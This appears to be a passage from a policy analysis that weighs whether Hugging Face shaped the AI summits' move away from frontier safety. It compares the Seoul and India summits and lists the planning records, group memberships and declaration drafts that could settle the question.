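If Hugging Face and its allies caused the shift, frontier safety should have done better at summits where they were less prominent. At one such summit, in Seoul, the hosts had already dropped "safety" from the title and broadened the aims, and Hugging Face had no known part in that decision. But governments there still agreed to work on risk thresholds, so a broader agenda did not have to displace frontier safety, and the shift in Paris required further choices by France.

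The other test of Hugging Face's influence is India's summit in February 2026. India chose "Impact" as the summit's label. Safety remained one subject among several, with one of the seven working groups preparing the summit assigned to safe and trusted AI. Hugging Face's known role, supporting the Resilient AI Challenge, was smaller than in Paris.

This fits the view that host governments set the agenda for their own reasons, and that many of them care more about gaining from AI than about its worst dangers. It isn't an independent test of that view, because India had co-chaired the Paris summit and joined all five of its preparatory groups. India may have continued an agenda it had helped to make, including whatever open-source advocates had contributed.

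### Records that could settle the question

The most useful records would be the organisers' planning papers from before June 2024. If an early version of the programme gave frontier safety its own theme, and Bouverot's team removed it after meeting with Hugging Face or Mozilla, the claim that these groups contributed to the shift would be much stronger. If the earliest version already had the five themes, there would be little reason to think the company's projects changed the agenda. The organisers' diaries and France's register of lobbyists could help show who met whom.

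The membership lists of the preparatory groups would show whether Hugging Face staff worked on public-interest AI, trust in AI or neither. According to the press kit, the organisers published these lists on the summit's website. Membership would prove only an opportunity to influence the outcome, so the minutes and any written contribution the company made to the autumn consultation would be better evidence.

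The most useful evidence about the declaration would be its successive drafts, with a record of which government or adviser asked for each change. They would show whether the trust group ever proposed a passage on catastrophic misuse, who cut it if it did, and where the phrase "Trust and Safety" came from.
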